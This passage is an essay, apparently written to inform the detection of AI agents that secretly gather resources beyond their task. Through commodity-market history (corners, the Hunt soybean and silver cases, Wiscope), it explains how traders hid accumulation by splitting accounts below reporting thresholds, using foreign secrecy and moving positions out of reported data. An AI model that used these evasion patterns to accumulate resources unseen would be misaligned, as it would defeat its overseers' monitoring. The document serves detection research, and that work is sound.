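# What commodity corners teach about detecting hidden accumulation of resources by AI agents

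## What a corner is and what a regulator can see

Several times, traders have built positions large enough to dominate a commodity market before anyone with the power to stop them knew how large the positions were, who held them or what they were for. How the traders stayed hidden, how long detection took and which responses worked may hold lessons for detecting AI agents that gather resources without permission. A resource-seeking agent is an AI system that acts over many steps and acquires computing power, money, credentials or access beyond what its task permits. These resources would help it pursue almost any goal.

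The best-known way to dominate a commodity market is to corner it. Traders corner a market when they control enough of the commodity's deliverable supply, and hold enough claims on future delivery, to dictate the price to those who owe delivery. Corners work through futures contracts, and most of their unusual features result from how those contracts end.

### How a futures contract works

In a futures contract, a seller agrees to deliver a set quantity of a commodity in a named month, and a buyer agrees to accept it and pay a price they fix today. The exchange sets the other terms, including the grade, the approved warehouses and the size of one contract, or lot. The buyer holds a long position, which gains when the price rises and carries a right to claim delivery. The seller holds a short position, which gains when the price falls and may oblige the seller to deliver. After the trade,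 a clearing organisation becomes the counterparty to each of them, so the seller owes the goods to the clearing organisation and need not know who will receive them.

Either party can leave early by making an opposite trade. About 99 per cent of contracts on the Chicago Board of Trade ended that way, according to *Cargill, Incorporated v. Hardin* (1971), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit on alleged manipulation of wheat prices. The rest end in delivery, usually with the short handing over a warehouse receipt (on the London Metal Exchange, a warrant) that gives title to a parcel of the commodity in an approved warehouse. Deliverable supply is the stock that meets the contract's rules and can reach such a warehouse in time. It may be a small part of the world's stock.

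Both sides deposit margin, which is money held against the position, and must add to it when the price moves against them. A rising price therefore drains cash from the shorts well before delivery. The *cotton quicktake glossary of terms*, from the cotton cooperative PCCA, describes margin as a performance bond rather than a down payment. Open interest is the number of contracts not yet closed by offset or delivery, counting only one side of each. It measures how much the shorts owe in total, but not whether they owe it to one holder or many.

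A futures market is in backwardation when a contract that expires sooner has a higher price than one that expires later. The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, gives the example of gold at $360 an ounce for January and $355 for June, a backwardation of $5. An ordinary shortage can cause backwardation. A corner can too, because the cornerer has power over only the contract that is about to expire.

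### A corner in numbers

Suppose that approved warehouses hold 100 lots of a metal, and one buyer owns 60 of them and holds futures on 90 more. The traders who sold those futures must deliver 90 lots, but they can find only 40. *Sheep in Wolves' Clothing* (Pirrong, 2019) defines a corner as a long position larger than the deliverable supply that the trader does not already own.

The shorts deliver their 40 lots. For the other 50, they must either buy back their contracts from the cornerer or buy some of his 60 lots and deliver them back to him. He names the price in both cases, but only up to a limit. As Pirrong (2017) explains in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, the shorts will never pay more to buy back a contract than it would cost them to bring in metal from farther away and deliver it. Suppose the shorts originally sold at $100 a lot and the cornerer asks $150, just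 under the cost of bringing in more metal. The shorts pay him the $50 difference on each of 50 lots, or $2,500.

He has also had to accept the 40 lots they delivered, at $100 each, so with his original 60 he now owns all 100. Nobody owes him anything any more, so the demand that held the price up has gone. If he bought his first 60 lots at $100 too and sells the whole stock at $80 a lot, he loses $2,000 of his $2,500. Traders call this stage "burying the corpse", a phrase that goes back to the meatpacker P. D. Armour. Asked why he did not corner December pork, Armour answered that murder was simple and disposing of the body was the hard part.

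The outcome quickly gets worse for him if he underestimates how much metal a high price will attract. The second column below shows the result if the shorts bring in 20 more lots from outside.

| | Shorts find 40 lots | Shorts find 60 lots |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts they must buy back | 50 | 30 |
| Cornerer's gain at $50 a lot | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| Metal he then has to sell | 100 lots | 120 lots |
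| His loss at $20 a lot | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| Result | $500 profit | $900 loss |

Real cornerers have done worse. *Manipulation of Commodity Futures Prices*, a 1953 comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, records that a trader named Howell made $270,214 on futures between April and July 1931, during his corner in corn, and then lost $1,250,000 getting rid of the grain. A cornerer can reduce the risk of such a loss by selling the next month's futures in advance, which gives him an outlet for whatever grain the shorts deliver.

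The cornerer buys his contracts from the same people he will later use them against. If the shorts in the example had known his plan, they would have asked $150 from the start, and he would have earned nothing on the 50 contracts and lost $70 on each of the 40 delivered lots. Pirrong argues that a corner is profitable only if the accumulation stays hidden, and he shows with a formal model how it can. Ordinary buying and selling fluctuates at random, and a cornerer's orders can pass for part of the fluctuation. A busy market is therefore easier to corner than a quiet one, provided that deliverable supply is small. In 1989 the Ferruzzi company built a soybean position five times the deliverable supply while accounting for less than one per cent of trading in the July contract.

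Secrecy alone proves little, though. Traders routinely conceal what they are buying, and most of them have no corner in mind.

### Squeezes, hoards and hedges

A squeeze is a price rise caused by short holders who must buy to close or fund their positions, whether or not anyone planned it. In the example, the price could still jump if many unconnected longs held the 90 contracts and the shorts had waited too long to find metal. Older legal writing often uses "squeeze" to mean a small corner, or uses the two words interchangeably, which has confused many arguments about who was to blame.

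Hoarding doesn't require futures. Someone who buys 60 of the 100 lots and holds them can raise the price for manufacturers, but nobody owes him delivery, and buyers can wait or use something else. The 1953 comment calls this "engrossing" and distinguishes it from a corner in futures.

A large honest hedge is harder to distinguish from a corner, because the positions can be identical. A cable maker that has promised goods at a fixed price may buy 90 contracts to protect itself against a rise in the price of copper, and may want delivery on all of them. The two differ in what the buyer does when the shorts cannot deliver. During the First World War some Allied governments took large long positions in wheat, and the price on some exchanges rose sharply. When it became clear that the wheat could not be obtained, those governments released the shorts from their obligations, because they wanted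 grain and had no use for money from trapped sellers.

A 1957 cotton case shows how much these distinctions can matter. On the last day of trading in October cotton, shorts on the New York and New Orleans exchanges owed 13,400 bales, and one merchant, Volkart Brothers, was long 12,100 of them. Other people owned only about 5,000 bales that inspectors had already certified for delivery. The US Department of Agriculture, which then policed futures trading, found that Volkart had manipulated the price and ordered a 15-day suspension from trading.

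In *Volkart Brothers, Inc. v. Freeman* (1962), the Fifth Circuit threw out the order. About 1,250,000 uncertified bales were in warehouses at the delivery ports, and the judges reasoned that the shorts could have had enough of them certified if they had started earlier. In their view, a trader who profits from a squeeze has not broken the law unless he caused it through planned action. Volkart's sales that day totaled $1.8 million, only $21,230 more than they would have at the previous day's closing prices.

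Pirrong considers this reasoning economically wrong. Many shorts are hedgers far from the delivery point, and it would be wasteful for them to prepare a delivery they will probably never make. Nor can all shorts close their positions early when one holder owns most of the contracts they need to buy back. If their failure to do so excuses the long, he argues, the law can never apply to a successful corner, since every successful corner catches some shorts who have not closed their positions. His argument is the stronger one on economic grounds. But the judges were worried that shorts might sell what they did not have and then ask the government to rescue them from the price, a concern that recurs in later disputes.

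### The legal test, and the trouble with intent

FIA's *CEA Manipulation Law Webinar* (2019), a presentation from the futures industry's trade association, lists four things that US law requires for a completed manipulation: intent, the ability to influence the price, an artificial price, and proof that the accused caused it. An artificial price is one that manipulation has pushed above or below the level that supply and demand would have produced. An attempted manipulation requires only intent and an overt act towards carrying it out.

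Three of the four elements leave traces in data. Investigators can compare a position with deliverable supply, compare the suspect price with prices elsewhere, and track when the position and the price changed. People often argue over these comparisons, but they are arguing about things they can count. Intent can't be counted in this way, yet the CFTC treats it as indispensable. In its 1998 settlement order on copper, *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation*, it called the intent to create an artificial price "the sine qua non of manipulation".

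A corner is hard to identify partly because the contract entitles a long to delivery. In *Indiana Farm Bureau* (1982), the CFTC held that a long who has not intentionally created or exploited a shortage may insist on delivery, or take whatever price a short will pay to avoid delivering. A cornerer does the same, and can also pass for a genuine buyer. The published version of *Sheep in Wolves' Clothing* (Pirrong, 2022) models a manipulator who mimics a trader with a real need for the goods, in a market where other traders cannot tell which of the two they face.

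Even a trader's admission that he tried to move a price may not be enough to prove manipulation. The CFTC accused the trader Don Wilson and his firm DRW of manipulating an interest-rate contract by placing bids that raised the payments due to them. The case involved no corner, but the same statute applied. According to the law firm Skadden (2018), the judge held in 2018 that the CFTC had to prove an intent to create an artificial price, not just an intent to affect the price. DRW had evidence that its bids were below what it thought the contract was worth. The CFTC lost, even though Wilson had made what *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation* (Goelman, 2019) calls "admitted (and successful) efforts to move the price".

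Pirrong thinks the difficulty is overstated for corners, because a cornerer has to do things that cost more than the available alternatives, and those acts give him away. Ferruzzi said it needed soybeans for export and processing, yet it took delivery of beans that cost around 30 cents a bushel more than beans on the ordinary cash market. This is good evidence for a court, but it comes late for anyone hoping to prevent a corner, because the shorts are already caught by the time the cornerer takes delivery.

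### Size, owner and purpose

Someone watching a market for a corner in progress needs three facts: the size of the position, its owner and its purpose.

Size means the whole position, including futures, metal in warehouses, and over-the-counter (OTC) positions, which are contracts made directly between two parties, usually a client and a bank, instead of on an exchange. Ownership matters because a trader can split a holding among several accounts. If the cornerer in the example spreads his 90 contracts evenly over three brokers, each broker sees only 30, which is below the 40 lots that the shorts can find, so none has reason to worry. In 1931 Howell used 16 accounts, and Cutten, another large grain speculator, used 35 at eight firms. The remedy is aggregation, which means adding together all accounts that one person or coordinated group owns or controls.

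A regulator with enough legal authority can establish the size and ownership of a position by compiling records, but it has to infer the holder's purpose or ask about it. John Mielke, who directed market surveillance at the CFTC, explained in *CTFC Surveillance of the Silver Market*, an article for the LBMA (the London bullion dealers' association), that his staff often contacted traders to learn their intentions. Staff also reviewed the data that commercial firms submitted to justify hedge exemptions, which let them exceed a position limit (a ceiling on one holder's position) when the position offsets a real commercial risk. But a commercial reason is weak reassurance. According to Pirrong, large commercial traders, who qualify for such exemptions, carried out most of the major corners of recent decades.

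### Four answers to "when was it detected?"

From the first trade, a broker knows a client's name, what is in the client's account, and whether the client pays margin on time. It does not see what the client holds with other brokers. An exchange sees its clearing members' positions and sometimes the names of the clients behind them. On that October day in 1957, a committee of the New York Cotton Exchange knew confidentially who held the long and short positions and how large they were. Volkart had also told the committee at what prices the firm would sell. The committee did not ask other merchants to sell.

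Large-trader reports list every position above a set size and identify its holder, so a regulator that receives them can add up one trader's accounts across brokers. Mielke described a further power, the "special call", with which the CFTC could require a trader to disclose cash and OTC holdings. But staff had to suspect something before they used it. For positions in London they worked through the British authorities, generally after an odd price movement, an unusual concentration of holdings or a credible rumour. The public has only prices, open interest and rumours. On Pirrong's analysis, the shorts are most likely to discover they are cornered when they try to close their positions and find one seller asking a high price.

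So a broker may know of a position years before the regulator does, and a newspaper may print a correct rumour while the regulator still lacks the name. A single "date of detection" would let anyone make a case look like a triumph or a scandal by choosing whose knowledge to count. Four dates avoid this:

1. when accumulation began;
2. when the first credible warning came;
3. when a body able to act knew the size and the owner;
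4. when someone took effective action.

The detection lag runs from the first date to the third, and the response lag from the third to the fourth. A long gap between the second date and the third means a warning existed but nobody with power confirmed it, which is a different failure from having no warning. Purpose has no date, because the parties often still dispute it after the market has recovered and the fines are paid.

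## From exchange corners to daily position reports, 1860s to 1979

No US government body collected traders' positions in the nineteenth century, so none could have known the size or owner of a corner while it was under way. The grain exchanges policed themselves. In 1868 the Chicago Board of Trade condemned corners as fraudulent and threatened to expel members who ran them. In 1888 one of its best-known members, Benjamin Hutchinson, bought most of the wheat in Chicago's warehouses and many September futures. Frost damaged the new crop, and traders who had sold short could not find enough wheat to deliver. They had to pay the rising price, which reached $2 a bushel on the last trading day of September, roughly twice what it had been a month earlier.

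The Board let the contracts stand. Its officers were traders, and its business depended on members honouring their contracts even when they regretted them. A member who thought a corner was under way could complain, but nobody had a list of who held what.

Congress considered many remedies but passed none for thirty years. According to *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (Berkovitz, 2010), a regulatory history by the CFTC's general counsel, both houses voted in the 1890s for a tax that would have ended futures trading. But the bill's supporters could not get the final version through the House before the session closed.

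### Reports in 1922, limits in 1936

The government first tried limiting positions during the First World War. It suspended wheat futures and persuaded the grain trade to accept a voluntary ceiling of 500,000 bushels on trading in corn futures. Herbert Hoover, who had run the wartime Food Administration, told Congress in 1921 that nobody had manipulated the corn market while the ceiling was in place. He thought speculative trades tended to cancel each other out as long as each was small, and that the danger came when one person handled most of them.

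Grain merchants opposed all regulation. The president of the Kansas City Board of Trade called the organised grain exchange "the most finely balanced commercial machine in America" and warned that a law would drive out the speculators whom hedgers needed to trade with. The House voted for position limits in 1921, but the Senate removed them. The Supreme Court then struck down what was left of the law because Congress had based it on the power to tax. The Grain Futures Act of 1922 restored nearly the same provisions on a sounder constitutional basis. Under the Act, a new Grain Futures Administration required reports of any position above 500,000 bushels but could not limit the size of positions.

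The grain speculator Arthur Cutten showed how little a reporting threshold achieves unless a trader's accounts are added together. Berkovitz counts 32 accounts at seven firms, in the names of friends and relatives, none holding more than 495,000 bushels. At that size, the accounts could have held almost 16 million bushels in total without triggering a report. At one point Cutten was short about 7 million. He wrote in 1932 that having "government clerks" scrutinise his larger trades was "galling beyond my powers of expression". When the government acted against him, the Supreme Court ruled in 1936 that the law did not cover manipulation that had already ended. Congress changed the law that same year.

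By then officials had also found a reason to limit positions without proving that anyone meant harm. The Grain Futures Administration studied the wheat market of early 1925 and traced its "wide and erratic price fluctuations" largely to five traders, each dealing in more than two million bushels. It found no concerted plan to manipulate the price. The Federal Trade Commission similarly concluded in 1926 that a big enough trader can disturb a market whether he wants to or not. Many manipulation cases fail because regulators can't prove intent, but a regulator enforcing a position limit has to prove only how much a trader holds.

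The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 ordered a federal commission to set such limits. In December 1938 the commission capped speculative positions in each grain at two million bushels, a figure from the 1925 study, and put the same cap on what one person could buy or sell in a day. The Chicago Board of Trade had objected that its own committees should make the rules, and its representative told the Senate, "We think we can do a better job."

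Congress exempted "bona fide" hedging, which it defined as futures trades that offset purchases or sales of the same physical commodity. The Federal Trade Commission had argued that hedging was self-limiting, since a merchant can hedge only the grain he deals in. That is true of an honest hedger, but the regulator still has to check each trader's account of his own business.

Two other gaps in federal law lasted for decades. The law limited "trading", which left doubt about whether officials could act against someone who merely held too much. Congress resolved this uncertainty in 1968, after a 1963 salad oil scandal had exposed it. Until 1974, federal regulation covered only a list of farm products, so metals had neither federal position limits nor federal position reports. That year, Congress created the CFTC and gave it authority over futures in every commodity.

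### How a position reaches the regulator

The reports of the 1920s developed into a daily system that the CFTC still runs. As a first step, exchanges report each clearing member's long and short positions every day, separating the firm's own trades from its customers'. In the CFTC's made-up example, the customers of "Firm A" are long 2,450 corn contracts and short 1,810. Those 2,450 contracts could belong to hundreds of farmers and speculators or to one person, and that person could hold just as many through another firm.

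The CFTC sets a reporting level for each market, ranging from 25 contracts to more than 1,000, based on open interest (the total number of open contracts), the size of positions traders usually hold, and deliverable supply. If a customer ends the day at or above that level in any one delivery month, the broker must report the customer's positions in every delivery month for that commodity, whatever their size. The reported positions usually make up 70 to 90 per cent of open interest.

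The broker also files Form 102, reporting who owns the new account, who controls its trading, whether it is connected to other accounts, and whether it is used for hedging. Staff may then require the trader to complete Form 40. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by Traders*, requires the trader to name parent companies, anyone who owns 10 per cent or more of the business, any outsider who controls its trading, and anyone whose trading it controls. The trader must also disclose people who influence its trading without controlling it, and any "express or implied agreement" with others. With the two forms, staff can decide whether a large account belongs to a new trader or to one they already know, in which case they add the positions together.

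The cornerer in the earlier example spread 90 contracts evenly over three brokers. If the reporting level is 25, each broker reports 30 contracts the next day. The forms show that the same person controls all three accounts, so the CFTC now sees all 90 contracts.

If he uses four brokers instead, with 22 or 23 contracts at each, none of them has to report him. Legally he is still a reportable trader, because the rules treat all the accounts he controls as one, but somebody has to notice him first. As one safeguard, staff check the exchange's figures and make inquiries when a clearing member carries a position many times the reporting level but names few or no large traders. That would catch a small broker with little other business, but 22 contracts would go unnoticed among the thousands at a large one.

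The special call is meant for cases that routine reports miss. A trader with a reportable position has one business day to answer it and must list open contracts, purchases, sales and deliveries for each day the CFTC asks about. The trader must also keep records of OTC contracts, positions on foreign exchanges and dealings in the physical commodity, and hand them over on request. A separate rule lets the CFTC ask brokers who their customers are. *Special Calls* (2007), the CFTC's proposal to change that rule, says the agency might need a call, for example, to see positions below the reporting level in a market that needed closer watching, or to check whether brokers were reporting accurately. The CFTC expected about ten recipients a year, each spending about an hour on the reply.

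So the most revealing information comes from the least used part of the system. The daily reports cover only positions on US exchanges.

In 2013 the CFTC revised both forms and began to identify accounts by how much they trade as well as by what they hold. An account that trades 50 or more contracts of one product in a day can now be identified even if it holds nothing when the market closes.

To judge whether a price is artificial, staff also need good data on the physical market. In 1978 the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the CFTC lacked reliable data of this kind. According to the GAO's report, *Regulation of Commodity Futures Markets*, the CFTC knew of deficiencies in its cash prices and had not corrected them. The CFTC and the exchanges also monitored the same markets largely independently, though they could have shared what they saw.

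### One buyer, several sellers: the Soviet grain purchases of 1972

The reporting system was built to identify traders who spread their positions across many accounts. In the summer of 1972, the US government failed to notice that many traders were dealing with the same customer.

After a poor harvest, the Soviet state grain agency sent buyers to the United States, where they negotiated separately and in confidence with several large grain companies. No company knew what its competitors had sold, and no rule required any of them to report a sale to the government when they made it. Between early July and early September, the Soviet Union bought about 19 million tonnes of American grain. About 12 million tonnes of this was wheat, more than a quarter of that year's US crop.

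Meanwhile the Department of Agriculture was paying exporters a subsidy that kept the export price of wheat low, so American taxpayers were helping pay for the purchases. The department changed the policy in late August, about seven weeks after the first large contract. By then the buyers had most of what they wanted, and the price of wheat was rising quickly.

The Soviet Union needed the grain and consumed it, and did not try to trap anyone who was short, so the purchases were not a corner. But the buyers had the same reason for secrecy as a cornerer, since each seller would have asked a higher price if it had known about the other sales.

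Large-trader reports could not have revealed the Soviet buyer's total purchases, because it had no futures accounts for officials to add up. If the grain companies hedged their sales with futures, their brokers would have reported those positions. Officials would then have seen several well-known merchants with large long positions, each with a genuine commercial reason and an exemption from the limits.

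Congress responded in 1973 by requiring exporters to tell the Department of Agriculture each week what they had sold, how much and to which country, and to report very large sales by the next business day. The department publishes the totals, and the programme still runs. The futures statutes in the U.S. Code (2015) include a section on what the CFTC may do when someone fails to comply.

This closed the gap that the Soviet buyers had used, because officials can now add up sales across companies by destination. It also made the information public, whereas the CFTC must by law keep the individual positions in large-trader reports confidential except in limited circumstances. But exporters may list a destination as "unknown" until they have settled it, so the published figures can show the size of a purchase before they show who is buying. And the programme covers only certain farm exports from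 one country.

### One family, several names: the Hunt soybean case, 1977

In the Hunt case, the regulator had the position reports from the start, and the dispute was over whether it could add the positions together. The brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, chief officers of the Hunt Energy Corporation, entered the soybean market in mid-1976. Federal rules limited any person, or group acting together, to three million bushels of soybean futures for speculation. By August each brother had reached that limit.

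*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt et al* (Swygert, 1979), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Chicago, describes what happened next. By January 1977 each brother held three million bushels for March delivery. Over the next six weeks they made eight trades on the same days, through the same broker, in almost identical amounts and at almost identical prices. On February 25 Nelson Bunker Hunt ordered 750,000 bushels in his son's name, and on March 3 another 750,000, divided equally among his three daughters. The children had not opened the accounts or placed the orders, and they could not pay, so their father lent them the money without interest. William Herbert Hunt and his wife transferred their shares in a family company to their three sons, and within a week one of the sons was buying soybeans for himself and through the company.

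On April 14 the family together held more than 23 million bushels for delivery in May, July and August, over seven times the limit.

The CFTC sued two weeks later and published the family's positions the same day, using its power to name traders it believes are disrupting a market. To argue that the positions should be aggregated, it relied on the matching trades, the transfers of money, and statements of the brothers' combined holdings and profits that a Hunt Energy employee prepared for them. The statements later covered the children who had been added. The court agreed that the family had acted together. It also held that the CFTC did not need to show that the Hunts meant to move the price or even to exceed the limit.

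The Hunts argued that the limit itself was arbitrary because nobody had shown that large positions moved soybean prices. One of the CFTC's own advisory committees had concluded in 1976 that position limits were of little use and that better surveillance should replace them. The agency's chief economist had then disagreed, finding that a large enough position can affect a market by itself. The court held that the agency had followed the proper procedure and had reasonable grounds for its rule, but did not try to settle the economic dispute.

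Chief Judge Markey accepted that the family had broken the limit but dissented on the remedies. He wrote that the Hunts had reported every trade to the CFTC on time and that the CFTC had admitted their trading had no effect on the price. Nobody had charged them with manipulation. He also noted that, under the ruling, the family could stay within a combined limit only if somebody tracked their combined position, yet tracking it was part of the evidence that they were acting together.

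Markey's first point matters for detection as well as fairness. The Hunts reported their trades, so the CFTC only had to work out how the accounts were connected, which it did within months. Cutten had kept his accounts too small to be reported. Between the two cases, regulators gained the data and the legal authority to combine it.

The CFTC was better at detecting the violation than at stopping it. When it sued, it alleged that the family had been over the limit since at least January 17, more than three months earlier. A judge refused an emergency injunction in May, and the Hunts kept the disputed positions until the contracts expired. In 1979 the appeals court decided that the lower court should have granted the CFTC an injunction against future violations, and told it to reconsider whether the family should give up its profits. The limit let the CFTC win without proving intent, but the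 ruling came too late to reduce the position.

### Clients without names: Wiscope, 1978–79

Aggregating positions by trader requires knowing whose positions each account holds. A foreign broker could hold one large account in the United States for one client or many, and the American firm carrying it might not know which.

On October 30, 1978, CFTC staff told the commissioners about large positions in New York coffee futures held through foreign firms, including Wiscope S.A. in Switzerland. The commissioners approved a special call. Four days later a staff member wrote to Wiscope asking for the name, address and occupation of every trader who held coffee futures through it, the size of each position, and whether it was for speculation or hedging.

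Wiscope refused. It said it was acting for clients who had told it to keep their affairs confidential, and that anyone who disclosed this information without consent could face prosecution under the Swiss criminal code. It offered to ask for the clients' permission. The CFTC soon filed a complaint, and in March 1979 it ordered Wiscope to close all its US futures positions and stay out of the market until it could show it would comply with requests for information.

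The order never took full effect, because one court suspended it on the day it was issued and another set it aside in August on a procedural ground that had little to do with Swiss secrecy. Judge Meskill (1979) explained in *Wiscope S.A. v. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission* that the rules required the commissioners themselves to authorise a special call, but the minutes of their meeting named only Wiscope Trading Ltd., a sister company in London. John Mielke, the staff economist who wrote the minutes, testified that the commissioners had meant to include both companies, and that the staff had known only that two related firms used the name.

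The CFTC then found a tape of the meeting. It published an edited transcript and tried to use it as evidence on the ground that it was now a public record. The court did not allow this. The judges acknowledged in a footnote that the transcript seemed to support the CFTC's account, but they thought a demand for such sensitive information, with such severe penalties for refusing, had to be made formally. They did not rule on whether Swiss law excused Wiscope.

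The court's ruling on the procedure is hard to fault, but the result shows how fragile the special call was. Nine months after the CFTC first asked for the names, it had no enforceable demand for them.

Later rules dealt with the parts of the problem that the CFTC could fix by itself. Since December 1981, an American broker that carries a foreign account has automatically been the agent for receiving any CFTC demand addressed to the foreign broker or its customers, unless they appoint another agent in the United States (Code of Federal Regulations, *Designation of agent for foreign persons*, 2014). Before the rule appeared, the CFTC had run into the same difficulty in silver, where foreign accounts concealed who was buying. The commissioners also no longer have to approve each special call to a trader, because they have delegated that power to the director of enforcement. In 2007 the CFTC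 proposed a similar delegation for calls to brokers, the kind at issue in Wiscope.

Neither change would have produced the coffee traders' names. Wiscope had received the CFTC's letter without any trouble and answered it within a week. The CFTC had no way to make a firm in Switzerland disclose what Swiss law required it to keep secret. Its main leverage was the threat to exclude the firm from American markets, which is serious for a broker that wants to keep trading there but much less so for a client who has already finished.

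## How the Hunts built their silver position and who knew, 1979–80

Bunker and Herbert Hunt, the brothers from the soybean case, set up a Bermuda company with two Saudi partners in 1979. In August, when it was only weeks old, the company was buying about 500 silver futures contracts on most trading days. That same month, a court set aside the CFTC's order against Wiscope. By the end of the year, the brothers and the company owned or had claims on 195 million ounces of silver. Reported government and private stocks in the United States totaled 339.6 million ounces.

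The most detailed account of the position is *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stockbrokers. The staff examined brokers' records and took testimony, but drew no conclusion about whether anyone had broken the law.

### How the position grew

The brothers started buying silver futures in 1973, and late that year Bunker bought about 20 million ounces of bullion at around $3 an ounce. According to *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, a chronology taken from a 1995 book by the economist Jeffrey Williams, they wanted protection against inflation. They did not trust the government to preserve the value of bonds, and Americans could not yet own gold. In 1976 companies they controlled took delivery of large amounts of silver from the Chicago Board of Trade. After that, until about July 1979, the brothers generally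 rolled their futures forward, closing each contract before delivery and opening a later one. This allowed them to profit if the price rose without taking delivery of the silver.

| Date | Silver owned or claimed | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1979 | 62 million ounces (37 million in bullion, 25 million in futures) | $375 million |
| 31 July 1979 | 123 million ounces | $1.1 billion |
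| End of August 1979 | 140 million ounces | $1.3 billion |
| 1 January 1980 | 195 million ounces (about half in futures) | $6.8 billion |

The first and third rows come from the chronology, which counts only the Hunts' share of the Bermuda company, International Metals Investment Company (IMIC). The other two rows are SEC figures for the brothers and all of IMIC. Despite this difference, the table shows that the position had roughly doubled by the end of July, when IMIC had barely started buying. IMIC added about 57 million ounces between July and December. Other relatives held several million ounces more.

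The futures market supplied much of the cash. Brokers pay out gains on open futures contracts every day, so a buyer can withdraw the profit while keeping the position. By the start of 1980, each $1 rise in the price of silver brought the brothers and IMIC about $97 million. The brothers' balance sheets at the end of 1979 showed about $1.4 billion received in this way. The initial outlay was also small. Even at the highest margin rates in late December, a $30,000 deposit controlled silver worth more than $170,000.

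### Twenty brokers, each with part of the position

The Hunts traded through about 20 brokers, six of which were large securities firms. At the end of 1979, these six carried 17,444 contracts covering 87.2 million ounces and held another 14.9 million ounces of bullion as security for loans. Together, the contracts and bullion made up about half of the family's silver. Two of the six firms, Bache and Merrill Lynch, had most of this business.

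Senior executives at the firms with the largest Hunt positions personally approved the risk. They knew that the Hunts were reputed to be enormously wealthy and had been in the silver market for years. But the SEC found that they lacked current information about the family's trading at other firms, its debts or its available cash. They did not insist that the Hunts provide it, and they did not ask the other firms. Exchange rules on knowing customers were either vague about the details or not mandatory. A firm that asked too many questions could also lose the account to a competitor.

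Even a broker who cared only about being repaid needed to know how much Hunt silver the other brokers held. At the end of 1979 the Hunts' accounts at the six firms held $1.1 billion more than the family owed. That would cover a fall of $11 an ounce, or 31 per cent, if a broker could sell the Hunts' silver at the quoted price. But in a crisis every other broker would be selling Hunt silver too, and without knowing how much they held, no firm could tell how far its own sales would push the price down.

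Staff at the Hunt Energy Corporation did have the complete list. They kept the family's books on silver, including positions, margin calls and loans. A company employee had also prepared the combined statements that the CFTC used in the soybean case.

### IMIC: a company with two sets of owners

Regulators could add IMIC's contracts to the brothers' own only if they concluded that the brothers controlled the company, and its ownership made this debatable. Trusts for the brothers' children held half the votes through another company. Two Saudi investors, Ali Bin Mussalam and Mohammed Aboud Al-Amoudi, held the other half. Bunker and Herbert owned only non-voting shares, but Bunker was a director of IMIC and Herbert was vice president. They and their brother Lamar also formed a majority on the board of the company that held the trusts' shares.

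Even IMIC's broker, Merrill Lynch, had nothing in writing that made the Hunt family responsible for IMIC's debts. Merrill executives testified that they had always believed the family stood behind IMIC, but when they asked for a guarantee in late March 1980, the Hunts' lawyers at first resisted. Bunker and Herbert signed it on April 1.

Comex, the New York metals exchange, told brokers on January 23, 1980, to count IMIC's contracts together with those of Bunker, Herbert, Lamar and Herbert's son Douglas. By then IMIC had been trading for about six months.

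### The clients of ContiCommodity

Other large buyers used ContiCommodity Services, the brokerage arm of the grain company Continental Grain. Two ContiCommodity executives described these buyers at a June 1980 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry's *Price Volatility in the Silver Futures Market* (1980). Norton Waltuch, a vice president, had been recommending silver since autumn 1978. In January 1979 a former colleague called him to ask about orange juice futures and put an associate on the line, Naji Nahas, a Lebanese businessman with Brazilian citizenship. Waltuch told Nahas that he preferred silver. Nahas opened an account and said he was willing to risk half a million dollars, but by May 1980 he owed the firm about $51 million.

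In May 1979 Nahas introduced Waltuch to Advicorp, a management company in Geneva that traded precious metals for Banque Populaire Suisse, a large Swiss bank. The bank opened an account at Conti that August. Advicorp also gave Waltuch orders for the company Gilion Financial and for Mahmoud Fustok, a Saudi. According to the chronology, these clients (the "Conti group") began buying at the same time as IMIC. By the end of August the group and the Hunts together controlled 33,691 contracts, or about 168 million ounces.

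Nobody at Conti found out who the bank was buying silver for. Waltuch had never asked whether it was trading for itself or for clients. He told the senators that with European banks "you do not ask too many questions, because you will not get ...". Conti still classified the account as a hedge because Advicorp said it was one. This only slightly reduced the margin the bank had to post, but it shows how little evidence a broker might require before treating a large buyer as a commercial user.

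Comex later gave the senators a list of 17 accounts that it thought might have acted for or with other traders to get around the position limit it imposed in January 1980. Eleven were at another broker, ACLI, and seven were at Conti; the Swiss bank's name appeared at both. Twelve of the 17 were linked to three companies, one of them Advicorp. Waltuch knew that the bank also traded through ACLI, but he said he learned only after the market had collapsed that Nahas and an Advicorp principal had an interest in accounts there.

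### Futures into bullion, and bullion into loans

From the autumn, both groups converted large amounts of their futures into metal, partly through exchanges for physicals. In these private deals, made outside the trading ring, a short hands over metal to a long and receives futures contracts for the same amount, which closes the short's position. According to the chronology, Mocatta Metals, a bullion dealer, agreed in late October to exchange silver for 4,583 contracts, almost 23 million ounces. Another dealer, Sharps Pixley, agreed to deliver 5 million ounces to IMIC. Through such deals, and by taking delivery on its contracts, IMIC eventually obtained about 57 million ounces of silver.

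These transactions were legal and common, and dealers had good reasons to want them. Philipp Brothers, a metals trader, had sold about 12,000 contracts short to protect the value of its silver stocks. As the price climbed, margin payments on the short position strained its resources, although the silver in its vaults was gaining value too. In January 1980 it sold the Hunts 28.5 million ounces for about $1.04 billion, in exchange for futures that closed almost half its short position.

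But the conversion took silver out of the regulator's daily reports. Walter Goldschmidt, Conti's chairman, testified that his customers' total futures positions fell after September. Waltuch had been arranging exchanges for the Swiss bank and Nahas since September or October, so some of that decline came from exchanging futures for silver held in vaults. Someone who saw only the futures positions would have thought the group was reducing its silver position.

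The Hunts also borrowed against their bullion, so they could raise money without selling it. According to the SEC's table of their silver loans, they owed eight lenders $271 million on August 1, 1979. By January 17, 1980 they owed ten lenders $522 million, and by March 27 they owed sixteen lenders $1.42 billion. The lenders included brokers, banks in several countries and Nahas, who lent $29.5 million.

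A careful lender could see the danger without knowing the Hunts' total position. Barclays refused to lend the brothers $100 million in early March 1980. One reason it recorded was that the loan would need so much silver as security that selling it after a default might push the price too low for the bank to recover what it was owed.

### Investors or manipulators?

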